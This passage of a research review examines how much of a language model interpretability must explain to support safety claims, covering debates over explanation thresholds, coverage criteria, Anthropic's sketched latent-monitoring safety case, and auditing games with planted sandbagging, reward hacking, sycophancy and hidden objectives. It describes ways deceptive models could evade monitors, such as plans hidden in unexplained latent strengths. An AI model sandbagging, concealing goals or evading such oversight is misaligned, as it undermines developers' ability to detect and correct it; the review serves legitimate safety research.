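Greenblatt set his own threshold by comparing a model with its predecessor. He estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would predict no better than GPT-3.5. The percentage is measured from a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs. He said he still had to check the numbers. The same argument applies to any newer model and its predecessor.

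Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7.0, the older model 2.1 and the newer model 2.0. The older model already recovers

(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98%

An explanation of the newer model that scores 98% might therefore cover only abilities the older model already had. A score of 99% is halfway between the older model's score and the newer model's. Greenblatt worried that an explanation covering 90% of performance would cover only abilities that were never a safety concern.

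Nanda called the argument compelling but questioned what the missing performance consists of. He thought most of the safety-relevant difference between the two models comes from a few crucial places where only the newer one is right. In the example, the newer model could owe its whole advantage of 0.1 nats to 2% of tokens on which its loss is 5 nats lower. An explanation could reproduce all of those improvements, do 0.1 nats worse on every token, and also score 98%. Greenblatt had already allowed that an explanation below the threshold may include what is new in the model, though the score can't show that it does. His argument therefore concerns how little an average score can establish, and doesn't rule out useful explanations below 98%.

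Nanda also suggested measuring the share of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 that an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the percentage. If GPT-2 has a loss of 3.5 in the example, an explanation with a loss of 2.1 scores 93% instead of 98%, and nobody has said which score is good enough. Shlegeris wanted something like "many nines of reliability".

They also disagreed about why explanations fall short. Nanda thought 99% might be unattainable because a model consists of many dull heuristics that interact in odd ways, and because removing one part disturbs the rest, for example when that part was cancelling another's output. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the removal rather than a wrong explanation. Greenblatt was open, in theory, to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation before scoring it. That would reduce the disturbance, but the retrained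 parts might also compensate for what the explanation misses.

The best explanations they could cite fell far short of 99%, even for single attention heads. Shlegeris guessed that replacing induction heads with simple code for induction would recover 10% to 20% of what the heads contribute, and Greenblatt said this was consistent with Redwood's causal scrubbing results. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words it has already seen. A loose description of this head accounted for 77% of its effect on the loss, while a more specific one accounted for 30% to 40%.

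Shlegeris proposed a requirement that excludes easy performance, such as what a model gains from grammar and word frequencies. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, derive an explanation from the large model, and add it to the small one. They would succeed if the explanation closed 80% of the gap between the two models' scores. Although 80% is much lower than 99%, Shlegeris and Greenblatt both doubted at the time that anyone could reach it.

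### Uses that need much less than 99%

As with any presence claim, a team looking for evidence of deception can succeed after explaining very little of the model. Greenblatt thought interpretability might help find inputs on which a model tries to take over, though other methods that use a model's internals would compete with it. Habryka suggested looking for cases where features for murder or deception fire on an innocent-looking question. He accepted that this would miss most deception. Another participant thought an ordinary probe would do the same thing.

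In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt listed several ways a partial explanation might rule things out, and gave a concern about each. A team could explain only the safety-relevant components, but it may not be able to understand them without understanding the rest. It could also choose tasks on which one model does much better than another. On one set of interview-level programming problems, he put GPT-4 at 50% and GPT-3.5 at 20%, so an explanation that solved 40% by itself would account for two thirds of the difference. He feared that achieving this would be as hard as reaching 98% on web text, because so much of the model is involved.

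Greenblatt's most optimistic comparison was with reading a model's written reasoning, which rules out some bad plans without explaining how the model writes. A dictionary might do the same. But reading the reasoning rules out a plan only when the model needs to write down the steps, and Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect that the part of the model a dictionary leaves unexplained would contain nothing interesting. He wanted researchers to test the idea directly.

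Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote in a comment that most people in the field don't think their work depends on explaining nearly all of a model's performance. He described a use in which a rough explanation would be enough. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "people believe this statement". If the two match on every statement that researchers can label, a probe trained on those labels could detect either. Researchers could collect all the features that fit the labels and accept a statement only when all of them mark it as true. Or they could trace where each feature gets its input and discard any that depends on reasoning about people.

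Marks cited a similar experiment on Waterbirds, an image-recognition task whose labelled data contains misleading cues that correlate with the right answer. The researchers worked out roughly which attention heads handled qualities such as texture, colour and location, and removed the ones most likely to pick up the misleading cues. The classifier then generalised better, without better labels.

Greenblatt found the idea reasonable but modest in scope. He suspected that Waterbirds is easy enough to solve even after a substantial part of the model is removed. In a language model, he said, researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear line between the real one and the rest. He also asked what advantage the idea had over training several different probes and checking the inputs to each. Marks had not considered that alternative and said it would be exciting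 if it worked.

Marks's proposal requires explaining only a small part of the model, not a set percentage of the whole. The team has to find every feature that fits the labels and enough of those features' inputs to tell them apart. This would give the developer a better lie detector, but the detector can support an absence claim only as far as its sensitivity allows.

### Running only the explained part

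In 2025, Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argued that current approaches, whether they use a model's internals or only its behaviour, will not give highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. One of his reasons was that proving a negative is hard. He asked how much of a model one would have to understand: "90%? 99%? 99.99%?"

A commenter answered that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run just that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. The reduced model might be good enough to automate research, or to act as a trusted overseer while researchers worked on the rest.

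Running the replacement instead of the original makes the third premise of the argument for near-complete explanation irrelevant, because the unexplained part can't do anything if nobody runs it. The safety claim then applies only to the replacement, and the original could still contain the circuit. The replacement also performs worse, by an amount that depends on the score and its baseline. For the earlier hypothetical model, with a loss of 2 and a zeroed-layer loss of 10, recovering 99.9% means a loss of 2.008. By the same compute law as before, that is as good as a model trained with about 92% of the compute, so a developer might well accept it. Recovering 50% means a loss of 6, which is worse than the bigram model's 4.5.

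Shlegeris agreed in principle but replied, citing the causal scrubbing results and the 2023 dialogue, that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it tried to explain. The higher scores from splicing a dictionary into the model don't contradict him, because they include latents that nobody understands.

Nanda raised a similar problem with the proposal itself. He wrote that SAE reconstructions could include a lot of unexplained content, either in the exact strengths of latents or in latents that don't quite mean what researchers think. If 60 latents are active on each token, and each strength can take 16 distinguishable values that its label doesn't describe, the strengths can hold 4 bits per latent, or 240 bits per token. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 16 bits. The strengths therefore have ample room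 to encode a plan that no label describes, and a replacement built from named latents could carry it out without anyone having read it.

To prevent this, a developer could run the model on strengths predicted from the written descriptions, as Gao and colleagues did at one layer of GPT-2 small. Nanda thought a stricter definition of "understand" might make the proposal work. He would still worry about a long tail of heuristics that make sense individually but do something unexpected together, and he thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could hide something in a system people thought they understood. He mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9%.

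The percentages in these two exchanges measure different things, so a developer could meet one standard and fail the others. Greenblatt's 98% to 99% is a share of performance above a simple baseline. In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda also said that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing a model's features would require listing around 99.9% of them. His 2025 essay tentatively defines a highly reliable safeguard as one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

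### Covering every part and every combination

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, ask for complete coverage of two things instead of choosing a percentage. They treat a model as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose arrows show which results feed into which operations. An explanation consists of annotations, each of which names a part of the graph, states a hypothesis about what it does, and gives evidence that the intended audience accepts, such as a derivation or an experiment.

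Structural coverage is complete when every node belongs to some annotated part. Compositional coverage is complete when a further annotation explains how explained parts combine wherever they meet. For example, if one part computes the risk from age and another the risk from blood pressure, we still need to know whether the model adds or multiplies them. A model counts as inherently explainable if it can be given both kinds of coverage, up to an annotation for the whole model. Merry and colleagues call this a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

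They use the criterion to account for common intuitions about simple models:

| Model | Structural coverage | Compositional coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with 5 inputs | Easy: each input adds its coefficient times its value | Easy: five contributions add up |
| Regression with 10,000 inputs | Easy, for the same reason | True but uninformative, unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups |
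| Decision tree | Each path from root to leaf is a rule | Exactly one rule applies to any input |
| Dense neural network | No obvious parts to annotate | Impossible without the parts |

The example in the last row is a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. It has 336 connections and therefore 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible sets of connections that might form a meaningful part. This number shows only that nobody can try every set, which is also true of a sparse network with a quarter of the connections, where there are about 10²⁵ sets. The stronger point is that a dense network has no missing connections to suggest where one part ends and another begins.

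The one model that Merry and colleagues explain in full is PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has 12 predictors, such as age, smoking and diabetes, and 3 interaction terms, which let the effect of one predictor depend on another. The model is a Cox regression, which has the form

hazard = (baseline hazard) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

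Each predictor gets an annotation. For age, the annotation is that each additional year raises the risk by about 7% to 8%, with the coefficient as evidence. Four more annotations combine the predictors into groups, such as demographics and treatment effects, and a final one explains how the groups produce the overall risk. That last step matters because contributions that add inside the exponential multiply the hazard, so two factors that each raise it by 50% together raise it by 125%, not 100%.

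Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications. Explaining a language model would require a similar division of labour, but the checkers would have no publication listing what each part does.

PREDICT has about 15 terms, each chosen and named by its designers, unlike a network with billions of learned weights. The criterion's coverage requirement would be easy to meet for a transformer. Someone could annotate every attention head with "moves information between tokens", every MLP with "processes each token", and the whole with "each module adds its output to the residual stream". These annotations would be true and would cover every node and every combination. They would fail only because the explanation must also serve its purpose for its audience, and a safety auditor would learn nothing from them about sabotage.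 Full coverage is therefore not very informative until somebody decides how specific each hypothesis has to be, which causal scrubbing also leaves open.

The second kind of coverage is still an improvement on a single percentage, because it would require a developer to explain what happens when latents for "this is a test", "who will read this" and "how careful to be" are active together. Merry and colleagues accept that people could report partial coverage, such as 90% of the structure, but caution against it because it is hard to know in advance which 90% matters.

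### How software certification uses coverage

Aviation regulators have long used requirements that look like these. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, asks developers to show how much of a program their tests exercise. The standard has three measures, and the more dangerous a failure would be, the stricter the measure it requires:

- Statement coverage: the tests run every statement at least once.
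- Decision coverage: every decision also comes out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): the tests also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a program opens a valve if A and (B or C) is true. Three conditions give eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Valve opens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
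| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The two tests in each pair have different outcomes, so each condition affects the decision. Decision coverage needs only tests 1 and 2, and those would pass even if the programmer had forgotten C. For a decision with 20 independent conditions, MC/DC usually needs about 21 tests instead of more than a million.

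Complete MC/DC still doesn't prove the program correct. Suppose the programmer wrote "A and (exactly one of B and C)" instead of "A and (B or C)" by mistake. All four tests would pass, because the two versions differ only when A, B and C are all true, a case none of the tests covers. A backdoor that needs a combination of harmless-looking features could escape a feature-by-feature check in the same way.

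The standard also relies on written requirements. Engineers derive tests from them and then measure coverage to find code the tests never reached. Such code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. Nobody wrote requirements for the individual parts of a language model, so an unexplained part doesn't deviate from any plan.

DO-178C's way of handling higher stakes would carry over well to interpretability. The standard expects complete coverage, with a justification for any gap, and as the stakes rise it makes the thing being counted more demanding rather than raising the required share of statements from, say, 90% to 99%. For a low-risk use, a similar rule might require a team to describe every latent at the chosen sites; for a riskier one, to show that the descriptions predict how strongly the latents activate; and for the riskiest, to explain how the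 latents interact. No team can meet the last requirement for a frontier model today.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers have already tried to transfer code coverage to neural networks. In 2017, the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

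Researchers hoped that tests that activated more neurons would expose more faults, as tests that run more code often do. Running a faulty statement in a program often exposes the fault, but a neuron can be active on thousands of inputs and contribute to an error only in a particular combination with others. The score can also be very easy to raise. If each neuron is active on half of all inputs, ten independent inputs will activate about 99.9% of the neurons.

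Later studies found the measure to be a poor guide to defects. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues reported no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural inputs the network misclassified. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues changed how they generated tests to increase neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to give a narrower range of answers.

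The share of a model explained could become misleading in the same way if it were made a target. A developer under pressure to raise it could write vaguer descriptions, count easy components first or choose a more flattering baseline. These changes would raise the score without improving anyone's understanding of the model. Before a regulator made a minimum share a condition of release, someone would have to show that auditors miss fewer problems in models with higher scores. Testing this requires models whose problems are already known.

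## Requirements stated as success at finding known problems

A developer could instead judge an auditing method by how often it finds planted problems. One team trains model organisms, each with a known flaw, and another team searches them without being told what the flaws are. If the second team finds nearly all the flaws, finding nothing in the developer's real model is evidence that it has no flaw of that kind, however little of the model the team has explained.

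The earlier formula depends on c, the chance that a search reaches the hidden aim, and s, the chance that the detector then fires. Nobody knows either value, but a test on model organisms measures their product directly, as a detection rate d. A clean result is much stronger evidence from a method that explains 5% of each model and finds 99% of the planted aims (d = 0.99) than from one that explains 95% and finds half of them (d = 0.5).

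### A hypothetical safety case from Anthropic

In 2024, Anthropic sketched a hypothetical safety case along these lines. The company made up favorable experimental results and didn't present the procedure as a plan or commitment. In the sketch, a model may be able to cause a catastrophe, underperform on purpose in tests, and interfere with its developer's oversight, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

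Its procedure has four steps:

1. Train dictionaries on all layers of the model.
2. List human concepts relevant to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and look for latents related to them. A weaker model labels every latent, and researchers also check which latents fire when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
3. Examine the candidates by hand. Separate latents of moderate concern, such as one for deception, from latents of high concern, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan.
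4. Monitor these latents whenever the model is in use. If a latent of high concern fires, end the session. If the latents fire more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

The developer never uses the latents in training, because a model trained against them could learn to avoid triggering them. The developer uses them to check for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. It tells the model either that this is a test or that nobody is monitoring it, and strengthens latents related to truth so that the model acts as if it believed the statement. If the model scores much higher when told that nobody is monitoring it, it was probably sandbagging when told it was being tested.

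The latents only have to work as detectors, and Anthropic doesn't assume that they match features the model really uses. The developer tests them on three model organisms that it considers representative of the most plausible kinds of malign AI. In each organism, some latents of concern fire in every instance of misbehaviour and don't fire in benign situations. Switching them off also prevents the misbehaviour, which is evidence that they help to cause it. If latents change their meaning between versions of a model, the developer has to repeat the whole procedure on each organism, without using any information about how the organism was trained.

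Three organisms can't show that the dictionaries contain every latent they need, so the developer also works out how much data to train them on. It measures how many examples, B, someone would have to add to the pretraining data to create a backdoor that works only in a specific context. It also measures how many times, R, a feature has to appear before a dictionary learns it. In the simplest case, the dictionary then needs at least this fraction of the pretraining data:

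R / B

If planting a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and a dictionary needs to be trained on 100 of them, the dictionary needs 10% of the data. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 1 trillion tokens, or 100 times the largest training run in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments. If the dictionary needs more examples than the backdoor took, even the whole corpus isn't enough.

The reasoning is that a deliberately designed backdoor should take fewer examples to create than a flaw that arises naturally, so a dictionary trained on enough data to catch the backdoor should also catch the natural flaw. This is plausible for flaws that come from pretraining. But an aim the model acquires later, while training on agent tasks, may have no examples in the pretraining data.

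The last check is a game in which a red team tries to produce a misaligned model that passes the whole procedure, and a blue team tries to catch it. The red team knows the procedure but not which latents the blue team is watching. It can build the model however it likes, as long as it can explain how such a flaw might arise in real training, for example through poisoned data. In the sketch, the blue team catches the misaligned model every time.

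### Anthropic's doubts about its own sketch

Anthropic doesn't think this sketch, or either of the two published with it, fully addresses the risk of sabotage. It considers missing features a hard problem, especially for backdoors from poisoned data. The experiments might show that a dictionary would need an unreasonable amount of data or number of latents, as in the earlier example of a secret phrase that would require about 10 billion live latents.

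A suitable set of high-concern latents may not exist either. A latent for harmful plans would probably also fire when the model writes about a fictional villain such as Voldemort. Ending every session in which it fired would prevent the model from writing such fiction, but exempting fiction might let a real plan go undetected. The danger a latent poses could also depend on the circuit it is part of, so the developer might need to analyse circuits as well.

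Success on model organisms is also much less reassuring if real misalignment arises through different mechanisms. To keep the game realistic, the red team must explain how its flaw could arise, but people could interpret this rule in ways that strongly favour one side. Given too much freedom, the red team could build a backdoor so specific that the game becomes unrealistically hard.

Anthropic also doesn't know where to set the pass mark. It is unclear whether the blue team succeeds if the red team wins one round, but the blue team then improves its procedure and wins all the later ones. Model organisms are difficult to make, so they may all be similar, and repeated rounds could tune the procedure to them even if the blue team never learns how they were made. The sketch has no target for acceptable risk and no probabilities for its steps, because both would depend on evidence that didn't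 exist yet.

### What a run of successes shows

The earlier limit for clean trials also applies here, with missed flaws in place of failures. If a method finds n planted flaws in a row, the lowest detection rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

d = 0.05^(1/n)

| Flaws found without a miss | Detection rate shown | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean search at that rate, if it was 10% before |
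|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.8% |
| 29 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.1% |

A method that misses nearly two thirds of hidden aims could therefore still get perfect results on the sketch's three organisms. The true detection rate could be much higher, but three results can't show that. To show a rate of 99%, the developer needs 299 straight successes, or 473 attempts with at most one miss.

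This arithmetic suggests an answer to Anthropic's question about the pass mark. If the blue team changes its procedure after a miss, the count of successes should restart, because the earlier ones came from a different procedure. The developer should also report every round it ran. A method that finds only 70% of flaws has a 34% chance of finding three in a row, but a 72% chance of doing so at least once in three separate games of three rounds. Publishing only the perfect game would make the method look more reliable than it is.

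As with clean trials, the organisms have to be independent and resemble real cases. Testing on three hundred organisms made by one recipe may show only that the method can detect organisms made by that recipe.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Success rates in actual exercises have so far been much lower than the sketch assumes. In a 2025 game run by Sam Marks and colleagues, teams of people searched a model trained to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. All four searched the same model, so we can't infer from this result how well they would have found other flaws.

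Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing programs that pass tests by hard-coding the answers. They taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

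An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, carried out the audits. It could chat with the audited model and, in most versions of the test, use one other tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of audited model and tool.

| Agent's tool | Needs access to internals? | Overall success rate |
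|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with automated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with automated prompts | No | 58.0% |

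The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, where it has learned to hide the behaviour, and use a separate AI model to supply many varied prompts. Without those automated prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and given the same weaker training. They lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models given the stronger training against confessing. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

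The SAE tool was clearly useful for one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one of the models, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the SAE, it noticed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and found the bias in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that don't need internal access.

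In another case, the agent had the evidence but didn't use it. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. A measured detection rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of tool, auditor and time limit. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what tools reveal and how well agents use it may narrow as agents improve, so these results may understate what a stronger agent could do today.

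Taken at face value, the success rates would support only weak claims that a behaviour is absent. If the detection rate d is 58%, a clean search lowers a 10% chance of a hidden aim to about 4.5%. On the hardest group, models trained with conversations and the stronger method to prevent confessing, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%, and a clean search would lower the chance to only 8%. Even finding the behaviour in all 56 models wouldn't show a 99% detection rate. It would show about 95%, or about 81% if success depends mainly on the behaviour, because there would then be only 14 independent trials.

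Real flaws might be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour directly through narrow fine-tuning, which tends to change a small, readable part of a model's representations. A flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more spread out. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

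### False alarms in a game about sandbagging

The table of straight successes assumed that the method never raises a false alarm. If f is the chance that it flags a harmless model, a clean result favours safety by a factor of

(1 − f) / (1 − d)

A method that flags every model has a perfect detection rate but never gives a clean result, so it can't support a claim that a problem is absent. If a method flags harmless and flawed models equally often, the factor is 1, so a clean result provides no evidence.

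Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested for false alarms by including harmless models. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with partners at Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. In the final game, the red team made five models, two of which were sandbaggers. The sandbaggers did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers check that the ability was still there. The password had to raise a sandbagger's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

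To win, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every harmless model. A referee also had to find the team's evidence clear enough. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers.

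Internal access was more useful here than in the agent's audits. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, while reading transcripts and trying different prompts had been much less effective. But the double negatives also triggered the probes on harmless models, and the blue team found the probe results hard to interpret, calibrate and check. This left the team with contradictory evidence, and it relied too much on the transcripts.

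In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test brought both sandbaggers to full performance. This revealed the one the team had missed, but some harmless models also improved, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that, in the short term, developers routinely use training to remove it. A developer that did this could avoid having to show that its model isn't sandbagging, and would need to show only that the training brings out the model's full ability. However, the method needs tests with clear correct answers, and password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms strategically.

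The researchers also tried SAEs and other probes after the game, and some looked promising. But they already knew which models were sandbagging, and they don't treat these results as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. They also decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models (five from this game and five from an easier trial) and one blue team. Their results are better evidence that this kind of audit can fail against a determined opponent than of how often it would miss accidental flaws.

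### Standards for the evidence in a safety case

A developer that runs such a game still has to decide what to report and what result is good enough. In a review published in January 2026, Lee and colleagues examined 112 studies and found that AI safety cases often don't specify either. Many claim that a system is no worse than some baseline, without showing that the baseline is safe or setting a numerical threshold. Many also don't state the coverage, independence or age of their evidence. Only six of the studies explicitly use evidence about a model's internal mechanisms, compared with about 40 that use behavioural tests.

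Lee and colleagues want every piece of evidence to meet criteria that include independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. In an auditing game, someone other than the auditors would have to plant varied flaws in a recent version of the model, others would have to be able to repeat the game, and the flaws would have to resemble real ones. Each safety case must also state its thresholds and the changes that would require new tests. The criteria are qualitative, so the developer must set the numbers. For example, it could commit in advance to finding 95% of planted flaws and to repeating the game after every major round of training.

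Barez and colleagues concentrate on the analysis itself. Besides stating the fraction of behaviours, features or computations they examined, teams should name their tools and the tools' limitations, and combine the analysis with behavioural and adversarial tests. A coverage statement for the SAE tool in *AuditBench* might read:

| Coverage of | What the tool dealt with |
|---|---|
| Layers | One, layer 50 of 80 |
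| Inputs | 50 general prompts |
| Features | The 50 strongest latents at each token, leaving out tokens where these had no common theme |
| Concepts | No fixed list, because the agent decided what looked suspicious |
| Planted problems | 14 behaviours in 56 models, with little overall improvement on chat alone |

The first four rows describe the search, and the last describes how well it worked. Both are needed because readers can't infer one from the other. With the same coverage of layers and inputs, the tool helped find the bias against regulation but not the hard-coded test answers.

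One of the scores that Barez and colleagues propose, behavioural coverage, measures how widely an explanation applies. It is the share of examples of a behaviour on which disabling the identified parts changes the behaviour by at least some minimum amount, τ:

behavioural coverage = examples with an effect of at least τ / all examples

The result depends heavily on τ. If disabling a set of latents changes a sabotage score by at least 0.1 on 90% of examples and by at least 0.5 on 40% of them, coverage is 90% when τ is 0.1 and 40% when τ is 0.5. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds like this may have no theoretical basis and need calibrating by experiment. Researchers could do this by planting flaws and checking whether explanations with higher coverage lead auditors to miss fewer of them. The survey prioritizes recall (also called sensitivity) and real cases in auditing a model.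 Outside high-stakes uses, it would generally let developers release a model based on rigorously defined practical thresholds, but it does not set those thresholds.

Someone also has to understand the evidence well enough to act on it. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers under time pressure, with AI tools writing much of the documentation, could produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. In August 2026 they proposed an additional document called an Understanding Basis. It builds on Assurance 2.0, a method for constructing safety cases and examining them critically, and has to show four things:

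- The argument is logically sound and supports its main claim.
- The argument rests on evidence and fact.
- Its simplifications are true enough for the decision at hand.
- It agrees with outside sources, or explains why it doesn't.

The requirement about simplifications especially matters for interpretability. "The latents are the model's features" is a simplification that is false in many known ways, such as feature absorption. A developer could still rely on it after showing that the differences between latents and features don't matter for the decision. A good record of finding planted flaws would be evidence for that.

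The decision-maker would also write a statement claiming to understand enough to decide, and listing what they don't understand and whether it matters. They would have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case. In an auditing game, one way to test prediction might be to ask them beforehand which planted flaws the auditors will miss.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, including one in which a fictional robotics company wants to use an AI coding agent that might be scheming. They found the method workable, and it led them to change the system and the safety argument as they went. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone. They propose that understanding should be sufficient for the particular decision, and they don't express this standard as a percentage.

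### What developers have to report

The law currently leaves most of these choices to developers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers must disclose about models they use internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly identical text, require developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. Developers must follow their plan and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so neither requires a developer to explain a certain share of a model or find a certain share of planted flaws.

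Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for the reports. For a model that might misbehave on its own initiative, the report would cover the model's means, motive and opportunity. The evidence about motive would include interpretability results, tests that tempt the model to misbehave, incidents of reward hacking, and logs of observed misbehaviour. A developer that found no worrying latents would therefore have to report that result alongside any misbehaviour it had seen.

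Developers' policies already mention the risk. According to Delaney and colleagues, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, has a capability threshold for models with "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and the company published a risk report the same month. Google DeepMind's framework describes safeguards for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that are robust to misaligned models. These provisions identify situations that need more care, but they don't set a minimum standard for the evidence that a model is safe in them.

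The deadline for reaching any pass mark would matter too. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. If the company had been required to pass an auditing game only before announcing the model, its staff could have used an unaudited model for six weeks.
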